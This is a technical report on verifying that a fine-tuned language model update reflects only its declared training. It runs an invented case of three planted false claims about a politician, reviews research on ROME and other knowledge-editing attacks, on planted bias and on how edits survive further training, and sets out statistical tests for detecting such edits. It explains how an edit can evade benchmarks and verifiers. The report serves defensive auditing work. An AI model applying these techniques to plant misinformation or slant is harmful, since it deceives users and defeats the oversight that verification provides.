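# Hidden edits in fine-tuned model updates: testing whether a model reflects only its claimed training

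## What the developer claims, and where an edit could hide

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often fine-tune an earlier version, the base model, by training it a little further on new text. They release the result, the update, with a statement of how they made it. The update contains a hidden edit if the developer deliberately changed the model's behaviour in a way the statement leaves out.

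*Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone publishing a model as better at summarising news articles because it was fine-tuned on a large news dataset. The model may really be better, but the same release could also carry edits that push users towards a political view or spread misinformation. Platforms such as Hugging Face, where people share models, do not check how an uploaded model was made. The paper therefore calls for tests that could establish that an update is "solely" the result of the claimed training; most of the difficulty is in ruling out other changes.

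This report uses an invented case as its running example. A developer releases an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its 7 billion weights, also called parameters. The developer says it fine-tuned the previous version, the base model, on 100,000 news articles in 2,000 steps of 50 articles each, so the model trained on each article once. The update summarises news well and its benchmark scores look normal. It also gives three false answers about one politician: that a court convicted her of fraud, that she voted against a pension law she in fact supported, and that a foreign company paid for her campaign. The base model answered all three questions correctly.

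### From 100,000 articles to new weights

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next; the software picks a likely one and repeats the process. The intermediate signals inside the model are its activations. Training compares the logits with the token that actually came next in the article, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token likelier. If θ stands for the whole list of 7 billion weights, one step looks like this:

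$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t, B_t)$$

Here *B* is the batch of 50 articles, *L* measures how badly the model predicted them, ∇*L* is the slope of that error with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the move. In practice, optimisers also carry over running averages from earlier steps. The base model is θ₀ and the update is θ₂₀₀₀, so the developer's statement describes a path of 2,000 small moves, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one.

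A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's state at one point on this path. The weights alone take 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so developers keep only some of the 2,000 states.

Many developers save computing resources by fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can leave that matrix unchanged, train two thin matrices with about 131,000 numbers in total, and add their product to the original. The developer can merge the add-on into the weights before release.

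Two honest runs on the same articles will usually produce different weights. One reason is the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that the seed affects the order of the training batches and the initial values of parameters. In the running example, the original weights start from the base model, so the seed affects the order of the articles and, under LoRA, the add-on's starting values. This can change many individual answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of one model fine-tuned with two seeds, where both versions score 60% accuracy but only 20% of their individual predictions overlap. A verifier, the party that checks the developer's claim, could fine-tune the base model on the declared articles to see what honest training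 produces. If this reference run and the released update disagree about the politician, the disagreement alone is weak evidence of tampering.

### Three claims in one statement

A developer who says "We fine-tuned the base model on these articles" is making three claims. The first is that the 100,000 articles were used in the training. The second is that no other data or intervention changed the base model's weights. The third is that any difference between the updated model's answers and the base model's comes from the declared training.

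Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the developer ran all 2,000 steps as described and then altered a few weights by hand. The data claim is then true, the nothing-else claim is false, and the behaviour claim is true of almost every changed answer but false of three. If the data claim and the nothing-else claim both hold, and people are querying the model that came out of the run, the behaviour claim follows. It is still useful as a separate claim because a verifier can test it one answer at a time without establishing the model's whole history.

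*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between assessment and verification. Assessment means discovering what data went into a model, while verification means confirming or refuting that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset. Finding nothing wrong in a dataset is not enough, since the developer may have trained on a different one. The paper lists the verification of training procedures as an open question.

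The verifier can accumulate evidence for the data claim by looking for traces of the articles in the update, or by repeating part of the run and comparing the results. But finding traces of all the declared articles does not establish the nothing-else claim. One extra batch of 50 false articles would lengthen the run by a single step, or 0.05%, and leave all those traces in place.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, treats this as the completeness problem. Auditors must be confident that nobody has left out anything that would change their conclusion, even though small, simple changes can have big consequences. According to the proposal, it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, for auditors to gain high confidence in a company's risk posture by analysing a single AI system in isolation. Its suggested remedies include rewards for whistleblowers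 and an accounting of the company's computing power. The accounting would help detect a secret second training run but would probably miss an edit that takes a few seconds.

Nuclear inspectors face the same asymmetry. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For 75 of these states, a little more than half, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it concluded this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether undeclared material was absent. It also limited its conclusion to declared material for 31 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol in force, because it needs the wider access to rule out undeclared material.

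### Four places where an edit can hide

The most direct way to hide an edit is to change the weights themselves. Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact by altering a few weights without ordinary training. ROME, a well-known method, modifies one matrix in one layer and needs only one example of the desired fact. Youssef and colleagues report that on GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, it produced the intended answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% when the question was reworded. These edits can also be fast. After first training a helper network, MEND changed ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter model in under seven seconds. MEMIT, which skips that preparation, took almost 170 seconds. PoisonGPT, a public demonstration from 2023, used an edit of this kind. In the running example, the developer could make the edit after step 2,000, or make it halfway through and then run the remaining thousand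 steps as claimed.

Training on undeclared data is still ordinary training, so the resulting weights look normal. The developer can mix extra texts in with the 100,000 articles or train on them before or afterwards. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) describes a trainer who uses a clinic's private conversations between patients and physicians, then claims to have used only synthetic ones from ChatGPT. In the most devious variant, the trainer fine-tunes a separate "teacher" model on the private conversations, then uses synthetic text to train the released model to imitate the teacher. The list of texts in the final run could then be accurate while omitting the source of the influence. The trainer in that scenario wants to avoid a copyright claim, but a developer with a political motive could use the same method. Small additions are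 also hard to catch. Reuel and colleagues note that a leading protocol for proving what data a model was trained on is not robust to them, as its designers acknowledge.

An edit can also be hidden in the declared data. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 articles repeat the false stories about the politician. The developer can hand over every article and every checkpoint, and the data claim, the nothing-else claim and the behaviour claim will all be true. The statement omits only that somebody wrote or picked those 200 articles for their effect. No check of the training will reveal this, so someone has to examine the articles. Even finding a false article doesn't prove intent, because newspapers make honest mistakes.

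Finally, an edit could be in the system that serves the model, even if the weights are exactly what the developer says. That system usually includes instructions that users do not see (the system prompt), filters, and stores of documents for the model to consult. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists system prompts and document stores among the things an investigator may be able to inspect without the weights. Some knowledge-editing methods work entirely through this surrounding software. Youssef and colleagues describe several that keep new facts in an external memory, which the model consults when a question touches on them, and one, IKE, that adds them to the prompt. With such an edit, visitors to the developer's website would get three false answers about the politician, while someone who downloaded the 7-billion-parameter model and ran it at home would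 get three correct ones.

### Why news is good cover

Three altered facts would stand out in an update that was only supposed to make a model more polite. They would be harder to spot in a news update, which is supposed to change facts such as who holds an office. The news update is also likely to damage some answers that no article contradicts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured this damage. They fine-tuned models on short factual questions, half of which the model could already answer reliably and half new to it, then tested each model on other facts it had reliably answered before. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters ended at about 85% accuracy on these held-out facts. Versions trained only on familiar facts stayed at 95 to 97%, so the damage came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.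 Accuracy fell further, by 18 to 19 points, on facts that the models had answered only some of the time. LoRA reduced the effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but did not remove it.

Training on new facts does more damage when they resemble facts the model has already learned. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model facts about invented places with city-like names, it began to make mistakes about real cities. When they used random strings of characters instead, there was almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. News articles mention many real people and places whose names and roles resemble those the model has already learned, so training on them risks the same kind of forgetting as the city-like names.

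Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found that errors also spread to related facts. They used LoRA to plant false facts (for instance, that the capital of France is Lyon) in four open-weight models, then tested facts linked to the planted one through shared people, places or things, up to five links away. Across about 139,000 pairs of a planted fact and a linked fact that the model had previously answered correctly, about 36% of the linked answers became wrong. Facts whose answer is a frequently mentioned entity, such as a politician's party or country, were the most likely to be affected. But Zhang and colleagues planted falsehoods, so their result suggests both how far errors can spread from an update and that a deliberate edit may leave errors in related facts for a verifier to find.

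How much of this applies to the running example is uncertain. At the rate Kaplan and colleagues found, an honest update would make the model newly wrong about 110 to 120 of 1,000 facts that the base model knew well. One pass over ordinary articles probably causes fewer of these errors than repeated training on bare facts, because it also teaches the model less. *New News* (2025) found that models learn news much better from training material generated from it, especially questions and answers, than from plain fine-tuning. An honest developer therefore has a good reason to add generated questions and answers to the articles, so their presence would not look suspicious, and a dishonest developer could hide three false ones among them. A developer who wanted the update to be easy to check could reduce the accidental errors by penalising the model for drifting from its own earlier predictions,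 which cut the loss in accuracy to 2 or 3 points in Kaplan and colleagues' work.

Three errors that all damage the same person are still odd. But among a hundred or more wrong answers, some will cluster by chance, and most users will never count them. Youssef and colleagues point out that people who notice a false answer tend to attribute it to the model's poor performance.

### What a verifier may see

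How much a verifier can establish depends on what the developer lets it examine. The usual terms, black-, grey- and white-box access, are unreliable here because papers define them differently, so it is safer to name the specific items the verifier can examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines white-box access as access to the weights, activations and architecture, and puts training data under a separate heading, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* also counts the training data and checkpoints as white-box access.

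| The verifier receives | This allows it to | It still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs: answers to its questions | Find the false answers, if it asks the right questions | Why the model gives them |
| Logits: scores for each possible next token | Notice a false answer gaining ground before the model starts to give it | What moved the scores |
| Weights of the base model and the update | Measure what changed, read activations, and run the model without the developer's serving system | The steps between the two sets of weights |
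| The full training record: data in order, settings and checkpoints | Replay parts of the run and compare results | Work that the developer left out of the record, and the motives behind the choice of articles |

At every level, the verifier has to know which model it is examining. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) says outside evaluators may need to be able to identify exact model versions. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that providers sometimes swap in weaker or compressed models without notice when demand is high.

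In the running example, anyone can download the weights, but the verifier lacks the training record. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data or even basic documentation of the training. Proposed reforms do not necessarily close this gap. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate access to the model from information about its training, and define three levels that combine the two. They suggest that the lowest level, outputs plus minimal information, might be suitable for a minor update to an existing model. That is reasonable for evaluating dangerous capabilities, which a small update is unlikely to add. It is poorly suited to finding hidden edits, because they need no new capability and fit easily inside a minor update.

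## Experiments that plant false or slanted answers

A developer who wants to hide three false answers about a politician in a news update needs a method that works on a 7-billion-parameter model, keeps benchmark scores normal and doesn't change the model's other answers about her. Experiments since 2022 show that planting the answers and keeping the scores normal are both fairly easy. Keeping the other answers unchanged is harder, so an edit often damages related answers, which a verifier can check.

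### Rank-one editing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test a theory about where language models store facts. A language model is a stack of layers, each containing an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the signal at each token separately.

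Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, complete 1,000 factual sentences, such as one that places the Space Needle in downtown Seattle. They scrambled the model's activations for the subject's name, which made the right answer 18.6 percentage points less likely on average. Then they restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. The MLPs in the middle layers had the largest effect when they processed the last token of the name. Restoring their activations there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

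This result suggested treating one of the MLP's weight matrices, W, as a store of keys and values. The key is a list of numbers that the layer produces when the model has just read a name, such as the politician's. Multiplying W by the key gives a value, another list of numbers, which later layers use to answer questions about her. To change a fact, the editor works out a new value, v\*, that would lead the model to the desired answer, and then alters W so that the politician's key, k\*, gives that value:

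$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}, \qquad W' k_* = v_*$$

Here *a* and *b* are columns of numbers, and *ab*ᵀ is the matrix formed by multiplying every number in *a* by every number in *b*. Mathematicians call such a matrix "rank one", which gives the method its name. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 8,192 numbers determine all 16.8 million changes, yet the edit can slightly shift nearly every weight. In GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, the edited matrix holds 67 million weights, about 1.1% of the total.

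The same formula shows why side effects occur. For any other key *k*, the new output is

$$W' k = W k + a\,(b^{\top} k)$$

so the disturbance depends on the single number *b*ᵀ*k*. ROME chooses *b* to keep this number small, on average, for keys collected from Wikipedia text. A question about the boiling point of water should therefore get the same answer as before. But a person whose key resembles the politician's will receive part of the change. Questions about the politician herself all start from roughly the same key, whether they concern her convictions or her birthplace. ROME tries to limit this by choosing a new value that preserves the model's general description of the subject.

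Meng and colleagues tested the method on false statements to which the models initially gave a low probability. On GPT-2 XL, the edit made the false answer more likely than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96% when they reworded the question. For similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more likely 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer planted the false facts just as reliably but reduced that figure to 40%.

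ROME edits work in only one direction. Changing a model's answer about Seattle's landmark does not change its answer about which city the Space Needle is in. A model edited to answer that a foreign company paid for the politician's campaign might therefore leave her out when asked whose campaigns the company paid for. Meng and colleagues warned that people could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation or bias to a model.

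### From a demonstration to success rates

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. They reported only one benchmark, ToxiGen, on which the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. ToxiGen concerns toxic language, so it was very unlikely to catch a false claim about the moon landing. Their company, Mithril Security, was also building AICert, a tool for proving which data and code produced a model, and they invited readers of the article to join the waiting list. They showed that the attack was possible, but reported no success rate and little evidence about side effects.

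In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the attack more systematically on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer and with in-context editing, which puts the false statement in the prompt. Some of the false statements were about everyday subjects (for example, that vaccines contain microchips), and others were about specialised science, such as the effects of bone-forming cells.

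On everyday subjects, ROME made the models give the false answer to a direct question between 45% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. Before the edit, they gave it at most 5% of the time. Rewording the question reduced ROME's success to between 32% and 70%. Results from fine-tuning one layer varied more, from 29% to 88% on direct questions. In-context editing usually did best, but it leaves the weights unchanged.

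These averages probably understate what a determined developer could do. Someone with only three answers to plant can try several methods and settings, and release the model once all three edits work.

Editing can also make a model more biased. When Chen and colleagues used ROME to insert a biased statement about gender, such as one linking women to poor performance in maths, the models gave the biased answer 88% to 96% of the time, up from 12% to 76% before the edit.

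Using ROME to plant a single false statement in Llama3-8b barely affected the model's general ability. Accuracy fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 35.8% to 35.2% on NaturalQuestions, which tests general knowledge. Scores for mathematics and logical inference moved by less than 0.1 points. Edits that corrected an error also had little effect, so these scores could not distinguish a malicious edit from a helpful one.

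*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark of malicious editing, reported still higher success rates. After editing with ROME, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the planted answer about 99% of the time and Mistral-7B gave it 87% of the time, up from 21–24% before editing. On the same four tests of general ability, Llama3-8B lost at most 1.3 points after edits that planted misinformation. For biased edits, the general-ability figures match those of Chen and colleagues to the second decimal place, so they are probably not an independent measurement.

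Ordinary fine-tuning can be just as hard to notice. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a commercial model to slant its answers about a politician without harming its general performance.

The stable scores are unsurprising, because a benchmark can detect an edit only if its questions cover the edited fact or something the edit damaged. Even if a 1,000-question benchmark included all three questions about the politician, the false answers would lower the score by only 0.3 percentage points. Normal benchmark results are therefore almost no evidence against a hidden edit of this size.

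### Planted answers that clash with the rest of the model

A false answer is more persuasive if the model can also give reasons for it. Cao, Yin and colleagues studied this in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026), using claims much like those in the running example. They took 2,178 documented positions of 261 public figures from OnTheIssues, a website that tracks the views of US politicians, and tried eight methods of reversing them in two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored each answer on whether it gave the false position and whether the accompanying evidence supported that position.

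The edits were often superficial. When Cao and colleagues used ROME to reverse Kamala Harris's position on gun ownership, Mistral-7B's answer began with the false claim that she supports an absolute right to own guns, but then described her as an advocate of gun control and mentioned a bill to ban assault weapons. Llama-3.1-8B's answer gave the false claim without evidence. In the running example, a verifier who asked why the politician voted against the pension law might get an answer about her speeches in favour of it.

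A skilled developer can remove this clue. Cao and colleagues found that an edited model would produce evidence for the false position if the prompt demanded it. They then developed an editing method that made the model's evidence support the false position even when users asked ordinary questions. A coherent explanation therefore does little to rule out an edit, though a contradictory one is still a good reason to suspect it.

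Edits also tend to have less effect on questions that combine several facts. A model edited to answer that a court convicted the politician of fraud might still answer that she can hold an office closed to anyone with a conviction. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the models answered 16% to 22% of such questions in line with the planted facts before editing with ROME, and 18% to 24% afterward. Because the scores were low even before the edits, some of the failures probably reflect the difficulty of the questions.

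Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, found that planted facts can affect more than a single sentence. They used rank-one changes to plant 1,025 false medical claims. After one edit, GPT-J presented nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar in answers to several different prompts. Across the full set, the text the model wrote about the edited subjects became closer in meaning to the false claims. The model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text, did not change.

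Han and colleagues conclude that the model can reason about the planted fact. Their similarity score is weak support for this, because text can become more similar to a false claim without reflecting the claim's consequences. The score does show that an edit can affect the model's output well beyond the exact question the developer had in mind. For example, after they planted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, words such as "gene", "cell" and "chemotherapy" became more common in the model's output.

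### Damage around the edit

Edits can cause errors in answers that the developer never meant to change, as well as leaving traces in the weights and activations that classifiers can sometimes detect. Mao and colleagues tested for these errors with questions outside the scope of each edit. After a ROME edit, only 41% to 50% of the answers stayed as they should have, depending on the model. With MEMIT, which can make many edits at once, the figure was 37% to 44%. The same kind of edit barely changed scores on general benchmarks, probably because the errors affect topics closely related to the edited fact, which few benchmark questions cover.

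In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) examined how editing one fact about a person affects a model's answers about that person's other details. They built Seesaw-CF, a set of 3,516 edits to details such as citizenship, birthplace or field of work, and tested five models. When they used the editing method MEMIT to change someone's citizenship, accuracy about that person's field of work fell by 31 percentage points in Llama 2 and 34 in Mistral. It fell by 5 points in GPT-J and rose by 4 in Llama 2-chat. Answers about the person's gender hardly changed in any model.

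Halevy and colleagues checked whether editing a fact about one person made models less confident about the same property of other people, such as their native language. They grouped the results by race, gender and geographic origin. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral was the worst affected, with average confidence falling in 26% to 38% of the combinations of group and property.

Some of the damage appeared in free text. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. They found more sexism after edits to a person's gender, and more xenophobia and racism after edits to citizenship. Some results were bizarre. After an edit that made the French mathematician Michel Chasles stateless, the model described him as "a legal concept that emerged in the wake of the Holocaust".

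Planting a single prejudice can also make a model's answers on other subjects more biased. Chen and colleagues used ROME to insert one biased sentence about gender into Llama3-8b, then measured how often the model gave biased answers to other questions. Averaged over five such edits, the rate rose from 64% to 86% on questions about gender and from 30% to 51% on questions about race. They call their attacks highly stealthy because knowledge and reasoning scores stayed the same, but a verifier who ran the bias test on both the base model and the update would have seen a large increase.

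An honest news update also breaks some correct answers, as Kaplan and colleagues found, so one new error about the politician's birthplace or early career would prove little to a verifier. A dozen new errors about her and hardly any about comparable politicians would be more suspicious, unless the declared articles covered her unusually heavily. But finding no such cluster would not rule out a hidden edit. MEMIT edits lowered Llama 2-chat's score on other facts about the same person by only about 1 point on average, and a developer can try several edits and keep the one that does the least damage.

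### Whether an edit survives later training

An edit made halfway through the 2,000 steps would have to last through the rest of the training. Somebody could also have tampered with the base model before a developer fine-tuned it in good faith and described that training accurately. The base model and the update might then give the same false answers, in which case comparing them would not reveal the edit.

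In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied how well edits survived in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They planted facts, fine-tuned the models on other material and then asked about the planted facts again. The table gives the success rates for 100 edits, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning questions. AlphaEdit, a newer relative of MEMIT, changes the weights only in directions that existing knowledge uses little. Full fine-tuning trains all the weights.

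| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 97% | 68% | 18% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | MEMIT | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | AlphaEdit | 93% | 58% | 22% |

Full fine-tuning barely affected the edits in GPT-J but reduced edit success in Llama 2 by about three-quarters. In GPT-2 XL, its effect depended on the editing method. LoRA was more consistent, reducing success by 10% to 38% of its original level. With 1,000 MEND edits, a variant of LoRA also lowered success by about 18 percentage points in each of four models, including the newer Llama 3.1.

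Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's edits last because the matrix that stores them is larger. But by their own figures, it is only 14% larger than Llama 2's, which seems too little to explain why its edits last so much better. Their explanation for AlphaEdit's fragility is more convincing. Its edits occupy directions the model otherwise barely uses, so later training can overwrite them without making the model worse at its new task.

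When fine-tuning removes an edit, the model does not necessarily return to the true answer. Cheng and colleagues edited a model to say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris, and after fine-tuning it answered London. In the examples they examined by hand, planted answers made of common words, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last longer than rare technical terms. A planted claim that someone was convicted of fraud might therefore be fairly durable, although a handful of examples is thin evidence.

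Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared planted facts with facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in its original training. Editing reduced the model's accuracy on 100 original facts from 100% to about 80%, and later fine-tuning reduced it little further. The planted facts were generally lost more easily during fine-tuning. One test fine-tuned the model on 60,000 samples of ordinary web text, the closest match to training on news articles. In that test, ROME and MEMIT edits lasted worst, while edits by MALMEN, which relies on a helper network as MEND does, lasted about as well as the original facts. When the later training used short factual statements in the same format as the edits, ROME's edits lasted best.

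Wen and Zhang removed any text related to the planted facts before fine-tuning. A real news dataset might include accurate reports of how the politician voted on the pension law, which would probably weaken the false answer faster.

The two studies disagree about whether excluding the edited layers from later training protects an edit. Wen and Zhang found that it did. When they trained only the last few of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, planted facts survived as well as original ones. But when Cheng and colleagues trained only the layers of Llama 2 that they had not edited, success for 100 AlphaEdit edits fell from 96% to 72%. One possible reason is that Wen and Zhang had changed a single layer, while AlphaEdit spreads its changes over several layers that have to work together.

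Neither study supports relying on further fine-tuning to remove hidden edits from a suspect model. The erosion also does little to hinder a developer who controls the whole run. The developer can ask the model the three questions after step 2,000 and repeat any edit that has faded, or wait until then to make the edits.

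## Testing the updated model by asking it questions

The developer in the running example can check its three false answers in seconds because it knows which questions to ask. A verifier does not know this, so however many questions it asks the updated model, it will discover the edit only if one of them is about an edited fact and somebody notices that the answer is false.

### How many random questions it takes

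Suppose an edit shows in the answers to a fraction *f* of the questions people ordinarily ask. A random question misses it with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that probability has to fall to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

If one question in 100,000 brings out a false answer about the politician, the verifier needs to ask about 300,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing one. After 1,000 questions with no false answers, the verifier can rule out, with 95% confidence, only edits that show on more than about 0.3% of questions.

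The fraction varies widely between planted behaviours. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, estimated it for 14 behaviours that other researchers had planted in a 70-billion-parameter model. In response to everyday instructions, constant flattery showed in over 80% of answers, so two questions would almost always reveal it. A habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed in around 0.01%, so it would take 30,000 questions to reveal. Another model became steadily more peppy as a conversation went on, which no number of one-off questions would reveal because a single answer cannot show the change.

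Generating 300,000 short answers can cost less than $10. In the summer of 2024, the cheapest commercial copy of an 8-billion-parameter model cost less than two cents for 650 short answers (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024, *Model Equality Testing*). But a person who spends a minute checking each answer would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. An automated grader is faster, but if it detects only half of the false answers, the verifier needs twice as many questions. It will also flag unintended errors. If the update gets 2% of ordinary factual questions wrong, the 300,000 answers will contain about 6,000 unintended errors and, on average, three planted ones.

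### Choosing better questions

Random questions mostly concern subjects that nobody would bother to falsify. A verifier could instead take the 2,000 people mentioned most in the news and ask 50 standard questions about each, including whether a court has ever convicted them and who paid for their campaigns. If the politician is on the list, these 100,000 questions should reveal two of the three false answers. They would probably miss the one about her vote on the pension law, because standard questions are unlikely to cover individual votes. Questions based on her record would catch it, but someone would have to compile such a record for all 2,000 people.

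Broad questions about each person are useful even when they don't cover the edited facts, because an edit can also worsen the model's other answers about that person.

The verifier should also ask each question in several ways. Chen and colleagues found success rates of 32% to 70% for reworded questions. At those rates, three to eight wordings would give a 95% chance of seeing the false answer at least once, if each were an independent try. More wordings are probably needed, since an edit that fails on one rewording is likely to fail on others.

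Questions in other languages are also worth trying, because a ROME edit made in English may leave the answer in Greek correct. The edit is tied to the politician's name, which has different tokens in another script. A difference between the two answers would be a useful clue, although honest training on English articles can also change a model's English answers more than its Greek ones. A developer could also plant the falsehood in a single language, perhaps the one the politician's voters use, so a verifier who tests only in English could miss it.

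### Comparing the update with honest runs

A false answer could come from a hidden edit or from honest training, because training on news also makes the model get some questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. To tell these apart, the verifier can train the base model on the declared articles, say, 19 times, changing only the random seed. It then asks these reference models and the updated model the same questions, and flags any question on which the updated model's answer falls outside the spread of the reference models' answers.

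Since the weights are public, the verifier can compare the probabilities of answers as well as the answers. This table shows the probability that each model answers "yes", using invented figures.

| Question | Base model | 19 reference runs | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the new finance minister in office? (true, and in the articles) | 3% | 82–96% | 91% |
| Was the politician born in the capital? (false, and not in the articles) | 6% | 4–45% | 38% |
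| Did a court convict the politician of fraud? (false, and not in the articles) | 2% | 1–5% | 94% |

All the honest runs learn about the new minister, so the update's changed answer about the minister is no cause for concern. The birthplace answer got worse in the update, but it also got worse in some of the honest runs. Only the answer about fraud distinguishes the update from the honest runs. Comparing the update only with the base model would have flagged all three answers.

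Researchers already use repeated runs similarly for other purposes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats the spread between runs with different seeds as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all", and judges any claimed effect against it. In that project, the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* is even closer to the verifier's problem, because its experiments fine-tuned models three times on their original instruction data and compared the results with the original fine-tuned versions.

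The size of the spread depends on what the verifier measures. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small and now old model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Pairs of runs gave the same answer 98% of the time on a task about sentence sentiment, but only 68% of the time on one about cause and effect. Agreement tended to be higher with larger training sets, though the correlation was moderate. Seeds can also affect a model's general tendencies. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five fine-tunes of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. That was the most extreme case, but a verifier with a single reference run at 0.73 could have mistaken an honest update at 0.82 for a tampered one.

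Asking many questions also causes false alarms. If the update is honest and the verifier has copied the developer's settings, the update is a twentieth run of the same procedure. On any one question, it has a 1 in 20 chance of giving the highest probability of a damaging answer of the 20 runs. Over 10,000 questions, that means about 500 false alarms. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of questions. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% would then require a threshold of 1 in 200,000 for each question, and measuring that directly would take about 200,000 runs.

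Giving each of the 20 models a single score is much more efficient. For each person in the question set, the verifier adds up how far a model's answers have moved against that person, compared with the other 19 models. The model's score is its largest total. An honest update will have the highest score 1 time in 20, no matter how many questions the verifier asks. Adding up by person also helps to catch a slant, because three answers that damage the same politician count together, while scattered mistakes mostly do not.

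If the update does rank highest, the verifier can reword the questions that drew suspicious answers about a person and ask them again. This shows whether the model gives the false answers reliably, but an honest run could have produced the same errors by bad luck. More reference runs are a better check on that. If the fraud accusation against the politician appears in none of another 100 runs, bad luck becomes a poor explanation for it.

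This test is practical for a 7-billion-parameter model. If the articles average 800 tokens, one run processes 80 million tokens. The usual estimate is six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a run takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over two hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Nineteen runs would take about two days. Asking each of 20 models 10,000 questions in five wordings produces a million short answers, which would cost about $30 at the prices Gao and colleagues found. For a model 100 times as large, the same 19 runs would need about six months of chip time, which the verifier could spread over many chips.

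The harder requirement is getting the articles and training settings, which the developer has to supply. If the developer misstates the learning rate, the reference runs may differ from the update on many subjects, and the verifier won't be able to tell whether an edit or an error in the description caused the differences. Reference runs also start from the same base model and articles as the update, so they reproduce any falsehood planted in either. The test will also miss an edit that changes an answer no more than a different random seed would.

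### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A two-sample test is a standard statistical method for checking whether two sets of samples come from the same source. Gao and colleagues applied it to companies that sell access to open-weight models. A customer who pays for access to Llama, Meta's family of such models, cannot see whether the seller has compressed it, fine-tuned it or added a watermark (a statistical pattern that identifies the model's output).

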